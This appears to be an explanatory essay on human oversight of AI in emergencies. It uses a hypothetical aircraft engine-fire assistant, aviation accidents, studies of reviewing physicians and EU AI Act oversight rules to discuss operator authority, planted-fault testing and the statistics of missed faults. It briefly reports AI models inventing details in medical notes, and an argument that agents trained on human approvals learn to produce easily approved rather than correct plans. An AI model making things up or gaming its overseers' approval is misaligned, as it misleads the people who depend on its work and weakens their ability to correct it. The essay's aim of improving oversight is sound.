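The Cessna pilot's assistant could give similar support by continuously marking fields within gliding distance. If the engine caught fire, the pilot would already have a field in mind and could give more attention to the six steps, although the markings wouldn't help the pilot remember them.

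The airline pilots received only one recommendation with a serious hidden flaw, and they had time to think about it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses a design that could fill this gap. Its 35 participants worked through 12 time-critical medical cases as a voiceover described each patient. They had no AI support in three cases, an AI summary of the information in three, and a summary with recommendations in six. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. Because each participant worked under all three conditions, researchers can separate the benefit of well-organised information from the influence of a bad recommendation.

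Designers can also ask operators to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but this didn't make physicians more accurate at classifying heart sounds.

### Review after the AI has finished

In some kinds of work, a person can check the AI's finished work before anyone acts on it. The system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, for example, interviews the patient by text but must not give a personal diagnosis or advice. It then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient for a physician to review and edit later.

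Physicians needed about 40% less time for a review than physicians in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation. But the reviewing physicians found the work mentally demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long.

The physicians' edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Independent physicians rated it better after the edits in four of the 60 simulated cases, worse in 13 and no different in 43. Some edits had other purposes, such as shortening the notes, which the raters may not have valued. The AI's diagnoses were also good to begin with, so there was more room to make them worse than better. According to the researchers, the editing physicians did consistently correct details the AI had made up. Their review was therefore useful, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a physician's approval makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate.

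This arrangement needs a pause between the AI's answer and its effect during which the patient doesn't get much worse, and emergencies rarely allow one. Even a faster version may be too slow. In Mo, a medical chat service described in the same paper, a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Waiting that long would use up most of the time for treating a torn aorta, and a pilot with an engine fire has far less time.

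Operators can still review a recording after the emergency. This may prevent the next accident, but it is too late to prevent the recorded one. It would be better for the Cessna pilot to review the assistant's responses to a set of simulated fires before the flight.

### Who has the last word

Designers can give the operator different amounts of authority. If the assistant needs consent, it proposes shutting off the fuel and waits for the pilot to agree. If the pilot has a veto, the assistant announces that it will shut off the fuel and does so unless the pilot stops it. The assistant can also act without human intervention, within limits that people set in advance.

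*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar range, from approving each decision to reviewing overall performance, and finds a weakness in every option. People who have to approve too much start approving everything. People who only monitor become less vigilant. People who review overall performance discover harm to individuals late.

The most important design choice for emergencies is what happens if the operator does nothing. If a pilot is too busy to answer, an assistant that needs consent does not act, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead, whether or not its response is right.

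A pilot must be very accurate to improve on an automatic response. As a rough calculation, suppose again that 20 of every 1,000 responses are faulty and that the pilot stops 12 of those. If blocking a sound response does as much harm as allowing a faulty one, the pilot does more good than harm only by blocking fewer than 12 of the 980 sound responses. The pilot would have to let through more than 98.8% of them, and under a consent rule would have to do so in time. A pilot who is also flying a glide may well fail to do this. But if a faulty response would be disastrous and a delay only inconvenient, even a slow and overcautious pilot would prevent more harm than they cause.

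#### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which is conventional software, not AI. It detects other aircraft by their transponder signals. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate by radio so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the system's designers assumed they would start within about five seconds.

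On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. A few seconds later, the automated collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

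The Tupolev's crew noticed, with about half a minute left, that TCAS and the controller had given them conflicting instructions. They had no reliable way to resolve the conflict, because the right choice depended on the instruction TCAS had given the other crew. When a response relies on two machines working together, an override that seems sensible in one cockpit can defeat it. German accident investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules later made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

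The controller was also in a poor position to supervise. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight of AI in air traffic control could fail because of heavy workload or unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors. At Überlingen, the unclear responsibility was between the controller and a machine.

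#### When the machine should act alone

The case for an automatic response is strongest when the operator can't respond at all. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. Many of the US Air Force's F-16s have an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions. The system, which is also conventional software, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out during a training flight and would probably have died if the system had needed his consent.

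That system has advantages that an AI assistant might lack. Its task is narrow, and almost every case calls for the same manoeuvre. It acts only after a pilot who was conscious and aware of the danger would normally have pulled up, so it seldom interferes. If it pulls up unnecessarily, the pilot usually loses only a few seconds. MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted without the pilots' approval, but its unnecessary activations were far more dangerous.

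An assistant that handles engine fires would have some actions that are safe to automate and others that aren't. It may therefore make sense to decide on authority action by action:

| Action | If the assistant is wrong | If it waits for the pilot | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the cabin heat | Little harm, except in icing | Smoke may enter the cabin | Act at once, and let the pilot reverse it |
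| Shut off the fuel | The aircraft loses its only engine | The fire keeps burning | Ask for consent |
| Turn the fuel back on after a fire | The fire may start again | No harm, since Cessna forbids a restart | Never do it |

These rules are judgements and would need testing. The second rule is the hardest to settle, because a pilot overcome by smoke can't consent. The designers would have to decide in advance what the assistant should do if the pilot doesn't answer, and how strong the evidence of a fire must be.

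### Training and working conditions

Operators rarely see a reliable system fail, so trainers have to stage failures. The Cessna pilot could fly a series of simulated engine fires in which the assistant sometimes skips the cabin heat step, gives the wrong airspeed or tries to restart the engine. The assistant should respond correctly in many of the runs, because otherwise the pilot may just learn to overrule it. After each run, the trainer would explain what the pilot missed and what could have revealed it.

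Some indirect evidence supports this kind of training. In Skitka's experiment, students followed fewer wrong instructions if their training had explained how people make errors with automation. The programmers who checked an AI agent's code fixed more hidden defects after seeing the results of their first tasks. By the end of Berger and colleagues' experiment, after practice, the interruption no longer significantly reduced the benefit of a specific cue. But none of these studies gave operators practice on faulty emergency responses and then tested whether they supervised a later emergency better.

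Employers can also plant errors during ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend putting known errors into an AI agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it still catches them. If that person misses them, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. An airline or flying club could plant errors in the lists that pilots approve on the ground, but not during a real fire. It would have to reveal each error straight away so that nobody took off remembering the wrong airspeed.

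Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to judge workers' performance. People tested with planted faults may also learn to do well on the test instead of the job. If the planted fault is always a missing cabin-heat step, pilots will soon find it every time but may be no better at noticing a wrong airspeed.

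A heavy workload can cancel the benefits of good training. In the formaldehyde plant's hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest. None of them managed this completely, because other alarms kept distracting them. Amazu and colleagues suggest better alarm management, which seems more promising than repeating the instruction.

Employers can limit how many systems each person watches, schedule breaks and divide long shifts. These measures suit a control room, where a colleague can relieve a tired operator, but the Cessna pilot has nobody to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing an AI system shouldn't benefit from approving its output. This too is difficult in a small aeroplane, where the pilot who checks the assistant's list also wants to take off.

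Employers also have to choose who oversees the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* distinguishes experts in the work itself from people trained to detect AI failures. An operator who supervises an emergency response probably needs some of both kinds of expertise. The pilot has to know the six steps and also that the assistant may perform a step in one fire and skip it in the next.

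### Whether AI erodes the ability to oversee it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, and after approving many, people stop paying close attention. People also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade. If developers use people's approvals to train the next version, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

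Part of this argument goes back to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It describes how operators must handle the situations an automated system can't, which are often the hardest, after having little chance to practise.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for long-term harm is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier research, software developers' descriptions of their own work, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. They did no new experiment, and these findings do not show that an operator gradually becomes worse at supervising emergencies. The Rwandan nurses are a closer comparison, although they were not working with AI. They retained the resuscitation skill they used at work better than the one they usually left to doctors.

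The risk may also vary between parts of the same emergency. Pilots rarely handle a real engine fire even without an assistant, so the assistant takes away little practice in the six steps. It could take away much more practice in skills they use on every flight, such as controlling airspeed or judging how far they can glide. They would need both of these skills after the fire had stopped the engine.

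Two studies give mixed support to the idea that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did, will solve the problem. In the diversion study, pilots who had continuous support during normal flight could prepare for an emergency and decide quickly when it came. In the web-agent study, an improved display made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, and several of their proposals would change the design of AI agents. But they argue that tools aren't enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation carefully and no display can make up for an operator who lacks the skill to use it. This seems right for emergencies, since the six-row display can remind a pilot to close the cabin heat, but the pilot still has to land the aeroplane in a field. Mitchell and colleagues recommend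 that people regularly do their work without AI, which for the Cessna pilot would mean practising the engine-fire drill and the glide with the tablet switched off. If an instructor scored these sessions consistently, a decline in skill would show up before the pilot faced a real fire.

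## What a combined test can establish

A simulator can show that a pilot failed to stop a wrong response, but often not why. Recall tests and interviews can suggest a reason, but they can't show whether the pilot would have failed. Examiners can get both kinds of evidence by using all three methods with the same pilots, as long as one part of the test doesn't give away the answers to the next.

### Five parts in order

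Suppose the assistant's manufacturer recruits 30 Cessna pilots and takes each of them through five parts:

| Part | What the pilot does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recall test | Writes down the six steps with the handbook closed | The pilot knows the procedure |
| Walk-through | Talks through a fire in a parked aeroplane, one cue at a time | The pilot knows what should prompt each step and what evidence to look for |
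| Checking stated responses | Reviews 40 of the assistant's lists, half of them with planted faults | The pilot can tell faulty lists from sound ones when there is time |
| Timed simulation | Flies simulated fires while the assistant responds, sometimes wrongly | The pilot stops wrong responses in time and leaves sound ones alone |
| Interview | Explains what they saw and decided, and what they thought they were allowed to do | There is a plausible reason for the result, which still needs checking |

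The recall test comes first because every later part mentions some of the steps. If pilots reviewed the assistant's lists first, the recall test would partly measure their memory of what they had read an hour earlier. The walk-through also has to come before the lists because it depends on what pilots think of without help, and after reading 40 lists, some with the cabin heat and some without, almost anyone would think of the cabin heat.

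The interview comes last because a question about the missing step would reveal the fault. It should follow the simulation immediately, and the interviewer should compare the answers with the simulator's recording, since pilots can remember indications that weren't there. Pilots should not learn how they did until they have finished all five parts.

This order protects the tests of knowledge but weakens the simulation, which matters most. By the time pilots reach the simulator, they have recited the procedure, talked it through and learned that the assistant makes mistakes. Using a different emergency in each part or waiting a few weeks before the simulation would help, but neither would make the pilots forget that the assistant can be wrong.

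The manufacturer could therefore send a second group of pilots straight to the simulator. If this group stops 40% of the faults and the pilots who did the earlier parts stop 60%, then 40% is the better estimate for pilots without that preparation. The difference would also suggest that the earlier parts work as training.

The parts shouldn't be averaged into one score, because a pilot who got full marks in the first three but stopped no faults in the simulator would average 75% across the four and still be unable to do the job.

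### Sound responses and pilots without the assistant

Many of the assistant's responses should be correct, both on paper and in the simulator. Correct lists on paper distinguish pilots who can spot errors from those who are suspicious of every list. In the simulator, correct responses show how often the pilot blocks one that would have worked.

Another group of pilots should fly the same simulated fires with the handbook but no assistant. Suppose they complete the drill in time in 85% of runs, while pilots with the assistant do so in 95% of runs when its response is sound and 50% when it is faulty. If the response is faulty in half the test runs, pilots with the assistant will succeed in only 72.5% of runs overall, and the assistant will look harmful.

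In normal use, faults might be much rarer. If 2% of the assistant's responses are faulty, its users will succeed about 94% of the time (0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%), which is better than flying without it. They lose this advantage once about 22% of the responses are faulty. These figures are invented, but a fault rate that high is plausible. The most successful model in Yuan and colleagues' aircraft benchmark failed in 27.4% of its runs, though it had no handbook.

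The manufacturer should therefore report the results for sound and faulty responses separately, then weight them by how often the assistant goes wrong. It can estimate that rate from simulator runs without a human supervisor, which cost much less than runs with pilots. This weighting still counts all failures as equally bad, though some may be worse than others. A pilot who is slow to close the cabin heat is in less danger than one whose assistant has restarted a burning engine.

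Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a large scale, though not in emergencies. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, only some of whom received AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which a test using only the fair system could not have revealed.

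### From noticing a fault to stopping it

To stop a wrong response, a pilot usually has to notice it, judge it correctly and act in time. Suppose pilots notice 80% of the planted faults in the simulator, judge 70% of those correctly, and act in time on 90% of those:

share stopped = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504

Out of 100 faults, the pilots notice 80, judge 56 of those correctly and stop about 50. About half the faults therefore get through, even though the pilots succeed at least 70% of the time at each step.

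The calculation works only because the last two rates are conditional, each counting only the faults the pilots had handled correctly up to that point. Suppose the researchers had instead tested each ability separately on all 100 faults, and found that the pilots noticed 80 unaided, judged 70 correctly when told about them, and acted in time on 90 when told what was wrong. The share they would stop on their own could then be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

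Supervisors' combined success rate would be 70% if they also noticed, and could act in time on, every fault they can judge correctly. It would be 40% if, out of 100 faults, the 20 they overlook, the 30 they misjudge and the 10 they are too slow for were all different. Multiplying the three rates gives 50%, but this assumes that the abilities are unrelated. They probably aren't, because an obvious fault is likely to be easier both to notice and to judge.

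For the same reason, the hit rate from the 40 lists can't replace the judging rate in the simulator. The examiner asked the pilot to look for faults in the lists, but nobody prompts the pilot to do so during a fire.

The calculation also shows where improvement would help most. Of the 100 faults, the pilots overlook 20, misjudge 24 and act too late on about six. If they correctly judged 90% of the faults they noticed, rather than 70%, they would stop about 65 of the 100. Acting in time on every correctly judged fault would raise the number stopped to only 56.

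The other parts of the test can help explain the losses. If the pilots who overlooked the missing cabin heat also left it out of the recall test, they need to learn the step or see it on the display. If they recalled it, the manufacturer should look at whether the tablet hid the omission or the pilots were too busy to check. A pilot who recognised the fault and did nothing may explain in the interview that they thought the assistant had the final say.

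A pilot who turns the fuel selector back before working out why it moved has stopped the fault but skipped the judging step in the sequence. Researchers should therefore count every fault that pilots stop, however they stop it, and use the three rates to find out at which step the other faults got through.

### How much a small test can prove

With 30 independent planted faults and the same rates, the pilots would stop about 15. The 95% confidence interval for the share stopped would be about 33% to 67%, so the test could not distinguish a poor group of supervisors from a fairly good one. Estimates for the later steps would be even less certain because fewer faults reach them. The judging rate, for example, would be based on only the 24 faults that pilots noticed.

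A perfect result also proves less than it seems to. Suppose 30 pilots face one fault each and all of them stop it. If pilots in general missed 10% of such faults, 30 in a row would still succeed about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no misses only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 trials, *p* is 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 10%. The manufacturer would need about 300 trials without a miss to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach the 0.1% that Sherry and Bashatah would accept for late interventions. One miss in the 30 trials would raise the bound to about 15%.

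These bounds assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials of the same pilot are not independent. Suppose three pilots fly ten fire trials each and stop every fault. If each pilot either always notices a missing cabin-heat step or never does, each pilot's last nine trials provide no new information about whether that pilot would notice it. The manufacturer effectively has three trials instead of 30, and the upper bound on the share of pilots who would miss the step is about 63%.

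Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per pilot and ρ measures how alike one pilot's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different pilots' results) to 1 (identical). With ten trials per pilot and ρ = 0.2, the 30 trials count as about 11 independent ones, and the bound is about 24%. If nobody misses a fault, the manufacturer can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value or estimate it from other tests.

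Each bound also applies only to the kind of fault tested, such as a missing step.

People who expect faults look harder than they would at work, and a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. The programmers checking an AI agent's code may have looked harder after seeing their first results. The EDPS warns that supervisors at work can become less vigilant because errors are rare. The success rate in a test full of planted faults is therefore probably higher than it would be at work.

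The most realistic trial is a pilot's first fault, especially if several sound responses came before it and the pilot didn't know the study was about faults. Using only each pilot's first fault would also largely avoid the problem of repeated trials. But each pilot can provide only one such trial, so establishing a bound of 1% would take about 300 pilots.

Airport security uses another approach, called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that screeners check during ordinary work, and tells screeners immediately whether they found them. This measures performance under real working conditions, but screeners may still learn that fictional threats are common. For pilots, the method could cover only the lists they check on the ground.

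### What Article 14 requires

Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to provide for human oversight. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, which are usually the developers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do it must be able to:

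- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

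The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisations that deploy it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, those organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a time limit, or require a test with operators. Its requirement for a safe halt is also hard to apply to an emergency response. If the assistant stops after turning off the fuel but before closing the cabin heat, the pilot still has a fire and an unfinished procedure.

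These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are:

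- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, some of which involve critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

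Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI systems in products covered by EU aviation or machinery law. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes the relevant aviation rules, and write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. A surgical robot could therefore come under Article 14 itself, while an assistant built into an aircraft would come under aviation rules that reflect it.

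Standards may eventually make the requirements more specific. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard published by DIN, the German standards body, has a part on human oversight that was open for comment until 7 October 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set how many seconds a pilot should get to stop a restart.

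### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, or researchers could observe people supervising the system and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions. This position paper doesn't report a trial of either method.

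Their sample checklist covers whether overseers have a stop button, have had adequate training, and know that they tend to trust AI too much. The Cessna pilot could meet all three requirements and still overlook the missing cabin heat. In Volvo's track experiments, the drivers knew they had to intervene and had working brakes and steering, but 28% hit the obstacle.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best one available. A checklist that asks only whether a safeguard exists makes this easier. In an example from the EDPS, Poland's employment service let advisers override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and advisers lacked time and training. An auditor who asked only whether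 advisers could override the algorithm would have missed these obstacles.

The EDPS document describes mistaken assumptions about automated systems, about the people who supervise them and about how the two work together. It doesn't interpret the law, and most of its examples come from areas such as welfare and policing. But several of the assumptions also matter in emergencies, and the combined test could expose them:

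| Mistaken assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The system will hand over control when it can't cope | Make the assistant fail in the simulator without an alert |
| Operators know what to do | Use the recall test and the walk-through |
| Operators have the authority to override the system | Ask in the interview, then compare the answer with the employer's rules and practice |
| Operators have a workable way to override it | Time them from the start of the fault until the danger is over |
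| Explanations improve oversight | Show faulty lists with and without an explanation |
| People and machines together do better | Compare the results with those of pilots who have no assistant |

Records from ordinary work can't replace these tests. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who checked nothing or from excellent supervisors of a system that was right 95% of the time, and a test with a planted fault would help show which.

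The main argument against testing is the work it requires. Langer and colleagues point out that it takes people trained in experimental methods, that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Small companies would find this especially hard. If the five parts take four hours per pilot, testing 30 pilots takes 120 hours and testing 300 takes 1,200, not counting the time needed to code recordings or run a comparison group.

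A flying club couldn't afford to run a combined test for every software update. A manufacturer that sells the assistant to thousands of pilots probably could, and it is best placed to fix any problems it finds. The club could then give its own pilots a short recall test and a few simulated faults, to check that they are at least as capable as the pilots in the manufacturer's study.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing empirically when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. For emergencies, that standard is probably too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A better reason to test is that a missed fault could kill someone before anyone can correct it. The checklist should still come first, because problems such as a missing stop button or an operator without authority should be fixed before running an expensive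 simulation.

Retesting can follow the same principle. After a change to the tablet's colours, a test with a few pilots might be enough to confirm that they still notice a missing step. If an update changes how the assistant responds to a fire, the manufacturer should first repeat the simulations without pilots to look for new kinds of fault, then plant any it finds in a new test with pilots.
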